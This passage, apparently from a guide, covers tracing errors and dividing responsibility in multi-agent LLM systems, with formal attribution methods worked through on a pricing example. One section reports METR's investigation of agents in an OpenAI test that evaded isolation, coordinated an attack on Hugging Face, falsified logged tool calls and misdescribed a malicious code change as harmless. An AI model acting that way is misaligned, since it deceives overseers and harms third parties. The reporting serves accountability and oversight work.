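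| No source | the retriever writes 40 without opening any list | reject prices that come without a source |
| Tool failed | the lookup times out or returns half the table | retry, and stop the run if the retry fails |

The wrong repair can do damage. Changing the 40 in version 6 to 45 would fix this quote, but version 6 was right when the company issued it, and an auditor checking an older quote needs the original figure.

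One step can also have two faults, so the remaining questions are worth asking even after one of them has revealed a fault. If the lookup times out and the retriever makes up a price, the developer has to fix the connection and also stop the agent from inventing prices. If the retriever had received both versions and used the older one, the search would have worked, and the repair would be closer to the one for a misreading.

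### How often each kind of failure occurs

Barke and colleagues sorted the critical failure in each of their 170 runs into one of nine categories. The table gives the percentage of failed runs in each setting.

| Category | Meaning | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or plan not followed | the agent skips required actions or adds unplanned ones | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
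| Tool output misread | the agent draws a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Information invented | the agent adds, changes or drops information without grounds | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Plan does not fit the request | the agent misunderstands the user's goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Request under-specified | the agent lacks information it needs | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
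| Request not supported | no tool exists for the action | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Invalid tool call | arguments are missing or malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Guardrail triggered | a safety policy or access restriction blocks the agent | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System failure | the agent cannot reach a tool | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

In absolute numbers, that is about 52 misread outputs, 17 inventions and 8 system failures. So an investigator with no other lead should probably compare the suspected step with its source before looking for invented facts. The groups are small, though, and the 2.6% for invention on τ-bench represents a single run.

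None of the nine categories covers a wrong document or a search that missed the right one. Opening a superseded price list would count as a failure to follow instructions if a policy required the current list, but otherwise it wouldn't clearly fit any of them. The categories' shares therefore can't show how often a source caused the error.

Automatic classification is also unreliable. With the best setting for each source, AgentRx matched the annotators' category in 47.0% of τ-bench runs, 65.9% of Flash runs, 46.2% of Magentic-One runs and 59.3% of the rest. On τ-bench, one version identified every misread output but none of the under-specified requests, which were the largest group.

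### Removing or replacing an artifact

Reading a document shows whether it supports a claim, but not whether the model relied on it. The usual test is to remove the document and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure the effect as a fall in log-probability. For one source $s_i$, this gives

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \setminus s_i),$$

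where $X$ is everything the model received and $Y$ is what it wrote. If the probability of writing "40" drops from 0.98 to 0.02 without the old price list, the score is about 3.9. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the investigator can repeat the call several times with and without the document and count how often the answer changes.

A high score means that the document influenced the step, not that the document was flawed. The discount rule would probably score high at s5, even though it was sound. Removal also cannot test documents that the step never received. To test the failed search at s2, the investigator would have to add version 7 to the input and see whether the retriever then reports 45.

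The investigator can often learn more by replacing a value than by removing it. Suppose they change the 40 in the list to 41 and rerun the team from s2. If the total becomes 4,920, the price came from the list. If it stays at 4,800, the retriever got the price somewhere else, perhaps from another document or from the model's training.

### Scoring many sources at once

The leave-one-out method removes each part of the input in turn, which takes one model call per part. This is easy for five documents but takes a lot of compute for thousands of sentences, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer calls.

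ContextCite (2024) instead removes random sets of sentences. According to *SelfCite* (2025), ContextCite records how likely the original answer remains after each removal, then fits a simple formula that gives each sentence one weight. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which makes sense if only a few sentences matter. Each new answer requires at least 32 model calls.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this with AT2, a method that does its removals in advance. They made 32 random removals in each of 2,000 training examples and learned which of the model's attention heads best predict the effect of a removal. This one-time step takes about 64,000 model calls. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass through the model. On several collections of questions and summaries, with 400 test examples from each, AT2 did about as well as methods that make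 many removals per answer. Averaging all the attention heads worked much worse for some models.

AT2 can also score the parts of a model's own written reasoning, which could help show whether the analyst's conclusion depended on the threshold at 5e. But it needs access to the attention weights, so it works only on open models.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a method with a guarantee. It turns parts of the input down gradually instead of deleting them. A gradient then gives a first estimate for every part at once, random combinations of parts help to correct it, and the few parts with the most uncertain scores get an exact test. To bring the error of every score down to about $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of

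$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

model evaluations, however long the input is. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the work. The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between parts have little effect. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, but that is a very small model.

### When two documents say the same thing

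Suppose the retriever had received the old price list and an old brochure, both with a price of 40. In this constructed case, either document is enough:

| Documents in the input | Probability of writing "40" |
|---|---|
| price list and brochure | 0.98 |
| price list only | 0.98 |
| brochure only | 0.98 |
| neither | 0.02 |

Removing either document alone changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, and an investigator might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both shows that the price depended on them. Any faster method of estimating leave-one-out scores, including the one by Liaw and colleagues, also misses this dependence.

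The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, handles this better. It averages what a document adds over all the orders in which the documents could arrive. If the price list comes first, it raises the probability by 0.96. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its value is therefore

$$\frac{0.96 + 0}{2} = 0.48,$$

and the brochure gets the same. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies this rule to documents behind a summary, partly because it gives equal credit to documents that contribute equally. An exact calculation has to test every combination of documents, so its cost grows as quickly as that of testing sets of corrections.

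Repeated facts are common. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for them in two collections of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In the first, 19.5% of 154 questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. For financial reports, 14 of 26 questions did. A language model did the annotation, but two people checked 60 of the questions, and their corrections suggest that repeated facts are even more common than these figures show.

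The researchers then took questions with repeated facts that a model had answered correctly, and hid parts of the document:

| Model | Questions | Still right with the marked location hidden | Still right with every known location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

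For these questions, hiding one location would usually have suggested that the answer didn't depend on the document, and that would have been wrong for roughly half of them. Hiding every copy of a fact together is better. When Yuan and colleagues hid the copies that a program had found, this closed 78% of the gap to hiding all the copies in their annotation.

Even then, the test shows only that the answer depended on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, hiding one copy, the other or both can't reveal which one the model used. An investigator could give the copies different values, say 41 in the price list and 42 in the brochure, and see which appears in the answer. But a model may treat conflicting documents differently from matching ones, so the result would only suggest which copy it used originally.

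### When the model already knew

GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 17 of the 32 questions correctly with every known copy hidden. Some of those answers may have been guesses or come from copies nobody found, but a model can also have learned a fact in training. A low removal score can therefore mean either that the document was irrelevant or that it contained something the model had already learned.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested whether existing methods can separate the two. They trained three open models further on cybersecurity texts. They then paired each of 1,987 questions with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts not used in this training. Four removal-based methods, including ContextCite, scored the passages.

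The rankings changed a lot once a model had learned some of the material. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the researchers used the scores to identify which passages came from the training texts, they were correct at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The second test is somewhat unfair, because the four methods weren't designed to identify where knowledge comes from, and the researchers had to add their own rule to turn scores into labels. The models' original training data might also have included some of the "unseen" material. Even so, deleting a passage does not delete what the model has learned. This problem matters less for the pricing run, because a company's internal prices are unlikely to be in a model's training data, than for an agent that answers questions about medicine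 or well-known software.

### KG-TRACES and steps that state their source

Developers could instead train a model to give the source of each step. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions that a knowledge graph can answer. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, and answering a question often requires a chain of triples. For example, the model can find the mascot of a baseball team in the American League West by going from the division to the Seattle Mariners and then to the Mariner Moose.

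The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Chat-7B to predict which relations lead from a question to its answer, to write out complete chains of triples, and to explain its reasoning step by step. Each step in the explanation has one label for its source, either the graph or the model's own inference, and another for whether it helped to reach the answer. A larger model, Qwen-72B-Instruct, wrote the training explanations and their labels after seeing the right answer, so it could write explanations to fit that answer.

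KG-TRACES answered 87.1% of questions correctly on WebQSP and 65.6% on the harder CWQ, compared with 85.7% and 62.6% for the best earlier method. The labels don't seem to explain the gain, since the model scored slightly higher, at 88.1% and 68.1%, when it used chains from the graph without the labels.

To check the labels, Wu and colleagues took 300 answers that contained both kinds of step. Another language model judged whether the chains supplied from the graph supported each claim:

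| Label on the claim | Claims | Supported by the supplied chains |
|---|---|---|
| from the graph | 1,745 | 1,414 (81.0%) |
| inferred by the model | 814 | 212 (26.0%) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the labels largely reflect where claims come from. The labels are informative, but they are least reliable for unsupported claims, which an investigator most needs to find. Of the 933 unsupported claims, 331 (35%) were still labeled as coming from the graph. Someone who checked only the steps labeled as inferred would miss them.

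Even a supported claim may not have come from the graph. The judge compared the claim's text with the chains, and the model could have written the same fact from memory. An investigator should therefore check a source label like any other claim. Labels are still useful because they make a step's source easy to look up. If the retriever had to write "40, from price list version 6", a program could confirm that the list contains that price and detect that version 6 is no longer in force.

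### Finding everything else that used a bad source

Once an investigator knows that a source was bad, the next job is to find out what else it affected. This is the backward slice in reverse. Starting from an artifact $a$, the forward search collects everything that a chain of arrows leads to:

$$F(a) = \{a\} \cup \{v : a \to \dots \to v\}.$$

Within the pricing run, a forward search from the old price list finds s2, s6, s7 and s8. The search is more useful across runs, where it can find every other quote that used the same price list (PROV-AGENT's demonstration included a forward query of this kind). Searching across runs requires every run to refer to a document by the same identifier and version.

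Suppose the retriever opened version 6 of the price list for 300 quotes after version 7 came into force. A quote is affected only if version 7 changed the price of the quoted product, so a program can recompute all 300 totals with the new prices and pick out those that differ. The company then knows which customers to contact.

A forward search should be wider than a backward search for a cause. In a backward search, too many links give the investigator irrelevant steps to check. In a forward search, an extra link adds only one more recalculation, while a missing link can leave a customer with a wrong quote. The forward search should therefore include every step that had the document in its input, even if the step's written reasoning never mentions it. The investigator should also look for copies, such as a price that someone pasted into an email template, because the graph may not connect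 them to the original.

The discount rule used in s5 is sound, so most quotes that used it may be fine. But other analysts could have misread the same sentence, so the investigator should find every step that received the rule and check orders of 100 to 199 units, whose price changes if the threshold is misread as 200.

### Errors in stored memory

Many agents save information from one run and read it again in later ones. If the pricing team misread the rule and saved the note "discounts start at 200 units", the error could affect every later order of 100 to 199 units, including those handled by analysts who would have read the rule correctly.

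*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studies agents that retrieve records of earlier runs as examples. If a wrong record causes a mistake in the current run and the agent stores that run too, the mistake can spread to later runs. The researchers tested several ways of adding records to a driving agent's memory and compared them with versions in which correct driving paths replaced the agent's own. The agents that stored their own mistakes did worse from the start.

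*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation from reproduction. In propagation, a stored error influences later behaviour. In reproduction, an agent draws a faulty general rule from its experience, acts on it, and then derives the same rule again from the results. The memory may then contain ten notes that discounts start at 200 units. These notes look like independent confirmation, but all of them originate from s5. An investigator can discover this only if every note records its run and source.

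Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how an error spreads through a conversation. They constructed 144 dialogues and, at one point in each, inserted either a correct or a wrong answer from the assistant. The wrong answer could then enter the assistant's memory, influence the user's next question, both, or neither. For example, a customer wrongly told that discounts start at 200 units might ask for the price of 200 without mentioning the rule.

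The influence of the error generally faded over later turns, but it lasted longer when it had entered through memory. The researchers also tried to undo the damage:

| Repair | Reduction in the remaining error |
|---|---|
| correct the user's questions | 27.5% |
| correct the memory | 70.2% |
| correct both | 98.3% |

The effects of the two separate repairs add up to almost exactly the effect of the joint one, so the two seem to fix different parts of the problem. The figures probably overstate what a company could achieve, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and knew what to correct. The two models in the main comparison were also small, with 7 billion parameters each.

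Deleting the first wrong note is therefore rarely enough. A forward search from that note should find the runs that read it, the notes those runs wrote, and any ongoing conversations that rely on a false premise. If a wrong note has become part of a longer summary, rebuilding the summary from its sources is safer than deleting it, since the rest may be correct.

Xiao and colleagues also found that an error could disappear from an assistant's ordinary answers but return when they asked about it directly. So after a repair, a developer should ask the pricing team at how many units the discount starts, as well as checking whether the next few quotes are right.

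## Assigning responsibility among agents and people

After a developer has fixed the price search and reworded the discount rule, someone may still ask who was responsible for the wrong quote. The question can mean which action caused the error, whose duty it was to get that action right, or who must answer for the result.

### Cause, duty and answerability

| Mistake | What made the difference | Whose duty it was | Who might have to answer for it within the company |
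|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | opening version 6 of the price list | the retriever's, if its instructions required the current list; otherwise that of whoever maintains the lists | the manager in charge of prices |
| s5 | misreading the discount rule | the analyst's | the developer who chose and tested the analyst's model |
| s7 | passing the total without looking at its sources | the checker's | the developer who designed the checks |

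Knowing what caused an error does not settle who neglected a duty. The calculator's multiplication at s6 was one of the causes of the 4,800, but the calculator did its job correctly. An agent can also neglect its duty without causing harm, as when the checker ignores the sources of a quote that happens to be right.

Identifying what caused an error does not settle who is answerable for it. A software agent can cause a wrong price quote, but it owns nothing with which to compensate the customer, and no penalty will matter to it. If someone asks why it used an old price list, it will write a new explanation, which may not match what happened. The people who built the agent, deployed it or gave it the task made the decisions that someone can question. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after their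 trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

For the same reason, the pricing company is responsible to its customer no matter which agent made the mistake. Who was at fault for the mistake depends on the facts. The developer may be responsible if the search tool had a known fault that put old lists first. The company that deployed the agents may be at fault for leaving version 6 in the folder, and the employee who used them may be at fault for ignoring a warning about the price.

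Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to establish compliance and responsibility, and auditability as the system property that makes this possible. They argue that accountability requires auditability, which seems right. Auditability isn't enough, though, because a company can keep perfect logs and still refuse to answer for what they show.

### Following the responsibility chain

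Nian and colleagues describe a typical responsibility chain that runs from a user to an agent, a skill, a tool and a service, sometimes with a human approval in between. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

In one example, agent A delegates a task to agent B, B uses a skill written by someone else, and the skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records only that B called the service. An investigator would probably start with B, although A set the task and the skill made the call.

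They propose two measures of how much of the chains a log preserves. Let $S_{\text{rel}}$ be the steps that matter for the organisation's policies. For each step $s$, let $\rho(s)$ be the true chain, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who gave the task. Let $\hat\rho(s)$ be the longest unbroken part of it, starting from the action, that an investigator can recover. Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of steps with a fully recovered chain, and attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length recovered:

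$$\text{AC} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{\text{rel}} : |\hat\rho(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}, \qquad \text{ACD} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{rel}}} |\hat\rho(s)|.$$

Suppose a sales employee gave the pricing team its task, the writer sent the quote by email, and three actions matter for policy:

| Action | True chain | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| s2: open the price list | lookup tool, retriever, planner, employee | all 4 |
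| s7: approve the total | checker, planner, employee | checker (1 of 3) |
| s8: send the quote | email tool, writer, planner, employee | email tool, writer (2 of 4) |

AC is 1/3, and ACD is $(4+1+2)/3 \approx 2.3$. ACD means little without the average length of the true chains, which is about 3.7. Both measures also require knowing the true chains, which nobody may know after a real incident. A team could measure AC in test runs, where it knows who delegated what, and use the result to estimate how much a real log would preserve. The paper makes AC one of the conditions for calling a system auditable, but gives no guidance on how high it should be.

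Skills can make responsibility harder to trace. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they found a skill contributed by a member of the public that downloads a script from the web and runs it immediately. A log could show that the agent used the skill, but not who wrote the script or what it contained when it ran.

A chain also can't adequately represent how several agents produce a result together. The chain behind s6 runs from the calculator to the planner and the employee. It leaves out the retriever and the analyst because neither gave the calculator its task, even though they supplied both of its false inputs. For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a subgraph, in which an arrow connects two agents if the output of one influenced an action of the other. In the pricing run, arrows would lead from the retriever and the analyst to the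 calculator, then to the checker and the writer. The paper gives no method for scoring a partly recovered subgraph, but the share of arrows recovered would be an obvious choice.

If the logs are gone, the text itself may still show which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern that only the holder of a key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, "agent-level attribution" was only 21.5% to 24.5%. Nian and colleagues call this non-trivial because other methods reached at most 4.2%. But random guesses among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the figure is a simple share of correct answers, the method did no better than guessing. The method also has to be in place before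 the run, and it can't show which agent gave another its task.

### Dividing responsibility among several mistakes

Most methods for locating errors don't divide responsibility. Qiao and colleagues' VerifyMAS, for example, can identify several agents as responsible for the same error, but it can't weigh one agent's responsibility against another's.

A simple causal model is enough for the pricing run. In this model, the run fails if s7 errs and at least one of s2 and s5 errs. The model assumes that two wrong numbers never cancel out and that a checker that does its whole job always gets the quote corrected.

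Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility based on how far an action was from being decisive. If $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action alone, the degree is

$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

or 0 if the action was not a cause at all. Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters could have changed the result, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

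In the pricing run, correcting s7 alone would have prevented the error in the quote, so $k=0$ and s7 has a degree of 1. Correcting s2 alone would not have helped, because the wrong discount would still have got through. The result would have depended on s2 if s5 had also been corrected, so $k=1$ and s2 has a degree of 1/2. By the same reasoning, s5 also has a degree of 1/2.

The Shapley value, which can also divide credit among documents, gives each mistake a share of a single total. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the mistakes in the set $S$ are enough to make the run fail, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ mistakes in all, the share of mistake $i$ is

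$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

In words, add the mistakes one at a time in every possible order and count how often each one tips the run into failure:

| Order in which the mistakes are added | Mistake that tips the run into failure |
|---|---|
| s2, s5, s7 | s7 |
| s5, s2, s7 | s7 |
| s2, s7, s5 | s7 |
| s5, s7, s2 | s7 |
| s7, s2, s5 | s2 |
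| s7, s5, s2 | s5 |

The checker's mistake does so in four of the six orders, and each of the others in one:

| Method | s2 | s5 | s7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) proposes a Shapley-type value and distinguishes its purpose from that of the degree of responsibility. The degree allows comparisons between cases, while the Shapley-type value compares the participants within one case, so it suits questions such as how to split the cost of a refund.

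Small changes to a definition also matter. The same paper has an example with the same structure as the pricing run, in which players 1 and 3 are responsible together, and so are players 2 and 3. The paper translates the degree into its own terms as 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible group that includes the player. All three players then get 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. Anyone who reports a degree should therefore state how they calculated it.

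There is some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the degree of responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than two simpler models did, including one based only on how far each player's count was off. This doesn't show that the model's assignments are fair, because people can agree on an unfair judgment.

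### When the checker's share is unfair

Both methods give the checker the most responsibility because the run fails only if the checker makes a mistake. The retriever and the analyst get less because a mistake by either one is enough to spoil the quote. The result therefore reflects the checker's position in the run and does not measure how careless the checker was or what it could have done.

If the checker's instructions covered only arithmetic, s7 contains no mistake and drops out of the calculation. The run then fails if either s2 or s5 is wrong, and both methods assign 1/2 to each. A checker might also have the duty to catch an error but not the means, for example because it had no access to the current price list. The formulas would still give it the largest share, although the fault lies with whoever assigned it a duty it could not perform. A company could also put a person at s7,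 have them approve a thousand quotes a day, and then blame them whenever a quote was wrong.

Adding safeguards makes this worse under the Shapley value. Suppose the company adds a second checker, which makes the same mistake as the first. Each checker then gets 5/12, while s2 and s5 fall from 1/6 to 1/12 each. The retriever and the analyst did the same things as before, but their joint share has dropped from 1/3 to 1/6. Under the degree, the retriever and the analyst stay at 1/2 each, and both checkers get 1.

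*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because this affects which events people call causes. If checkers at the company had never opened a price list, the sudden appearance of an old list at s2 might seem more like the cause than s7. But the refinement can also excuse a bad habit, because neglect becomes normal if every checker neglects its duty.

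Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. In one of their examples, a doctor's treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know the drug was dangerous for such patients, the degree of responsibility may be 1 and the degree of blame 0. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is judged by what the doctor should have known.

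Formally, the degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect before acting. It is the average over the situations the agent considers possible (or ought to), weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{\text{situations}} \Pr(\text{situation}) \times \text{responsibility in that situation}.$$

Take the retriever at s2, and suppose again that the analyst reads the discount rule correctly one time in three and the checker misses nine wrong quotes in ten. If the retriever received both lists with their dates, it should have known that version 6 was old. When the checker misses the problem, s2 has a degree of 1 if the analyst is right and 1/2 if the analyst is wrong, so the blame is

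$$0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.6.$$

If the retriever saw only version 6, and one list in a hundred is out of date with no sign of it, the blame is a hundredth of that, or 0.006. This seems closer to what people mean by fault than either 1/2 or 1/6. It still leaves out the agent's intentions and alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern acknowledge both seem necessary for judging moral responsibility.

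### Outcomes that the log does not contain

All these values depend on what would have happened without some of the mistakes. Three possible mistakes make eight combinations, and the log records the outcome of only one, in which all three occurred and the run failed. Simple arithmetic gives the total for the other combinations in which the checker passes whatever it receives, but it can't show what a diligent checker would have done.

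The simple model assumes that a diligent checker always catches a wrong quote. If it would catch only three in four, the checker's Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the values for s2 and s5 rise from 1/6 to 1/4 each. Re-execution can estimate the missing outcomes, but each combination takes many runs. Chockler and Halpern show that computing the degree of responsibility is hard in general, even with a complete causal model, so no fast method is known for large models.

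An exact fraction of responsibility can therefore give a false sense of precision. For most purposes, it is probably enough to say which mistakes were together sufficient to cause the failure and which single corrections would have prevented it, and to state the assumptions behind both.

### Who did what in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which its agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and a large group attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what the agents did. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

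The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of one agent. The board's 1.2 million entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files once the researchers had put split files back together. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the researchers could follow an idea or an instruction from one agent to the next. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

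OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether the set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. METR found the writers of only three of those 15 messages in the transcripts, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then searched for every agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the board's address, which produced nearly 1,200 transcripts.

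In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI analyst traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent but not a specific action. This is a good way to check a set of logs because it compares them with a separately collected source. But it can't detect agents that communicated only by other routes. METR found several such routes, which it thinks carried a small minority of the messages.

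The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. To put events in order, the researchers found moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example after running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and estimated them again, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. This test is easier than the real task because known times tend to come in clusters. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, enough to reverse the apparent order of an instruction and the action that followed it.

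The agents chose their own names, and METR at first mistook one of them for a project phase. By 13 July, only 19 names on the board had a published key that others could use to verify their signatures.

The agents also tampered with some of the records. At least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that show a different command from the one the system ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Transcripts also lost some activity when the agents' computing environments restarted. METR believes it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

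There was too much material for people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote more than a thousand pages. It took METR some time to notice some of their errors. One analyst agent left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. In one case, an attacking agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating itself. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

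Even a perfect reconstruction would be hard to turn into shares of responsibility. Agents gave each other tasks, which created chains of delegation that nobody had designed. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. Hundreds of others were pursuing the same goal and could often have replaced one another. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility becomes very small in such cases. For example, each voter in an election won 1,001–0 has a degree of 1/501. The people who ran the test still have to answer for what the agents did together, even if 700 agents each get a value close to zero.

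The report doesn't assess those people. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, selected the transcripts and could remove non-public information before publication. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the credits. Still, the organisation most likely to be answerable controlled the evidence, so the report is best read as an account of what the agents did rather than a verdict on OpenAI.

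### What the EU AI Act requires

No general law requires companies to log everything their agents do. The EU AI Act comes closest, but its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A team of agents that quotes prices for goods would not normally be classed as high-risk, but it would be if it priced life or health insurance for individuals.

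| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider (whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) | build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
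| 18 | provider | keep the technical documentation for ten years |

Companies do not have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

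The duties would give an investigator only limited help. Article 12 requires systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it specifies exact fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It doesn't expressly require each agent's complete input, the handoffs between agents, links from a claim to its source, or signatures on the log. A company could probably comply even if its record of the pricing run omitted which version of the price list the retriever opened. Technical standards may add detail.

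Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If a customer discovers an error after seven months, the company may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep logs for longer. The logging duties also don't determine who pays for the harm; that depends mostly on contracts and other laws.

### What a defensible assignment needs

Someone who has to defend an assignment of responsibility, whether to a manager, a court or the person harmed, needs five things.

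- **Agent identities.** Every action should carry an identifier for the agent, its model and its version. The system should issue these identifiers, because agents that name themselves can share names or change them.
- **Written duties.** The instructions must have existed before the run. If the checker's duty to look at sources appears only in a document written after the complaint, s7 was not a breach of it.
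- **Complete handoffs.** The log should show what each agent received and passed on, who gave it the task, and which people approved what.
- **Protected logs.** The agents must be unable to alter the record, and ideally someone other than the party that may have to answer should hold a copy.
- **A stated causal rule.** The investigator should say which definition of the decisive step they used and what they assumed about the outcomes of corrections, since s2 is the cause under some rules and s7 under others.

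The result for the pricing run could read as follows. The quote was wrong because the price, the discount or both were wrong and the checker passed it. Correcting the checker's mistake alone would have prevented this, assuming that a diligent checker would have noticed the error. The checker's instructions covered sources, and the log shows that it could have opened the current list but didn't. The analyst misread a clear rule. The retriever saw only version 6, so the person who left that version in the folder is responsible for the error at s2. The company is responsible to the customer for all of these errors.
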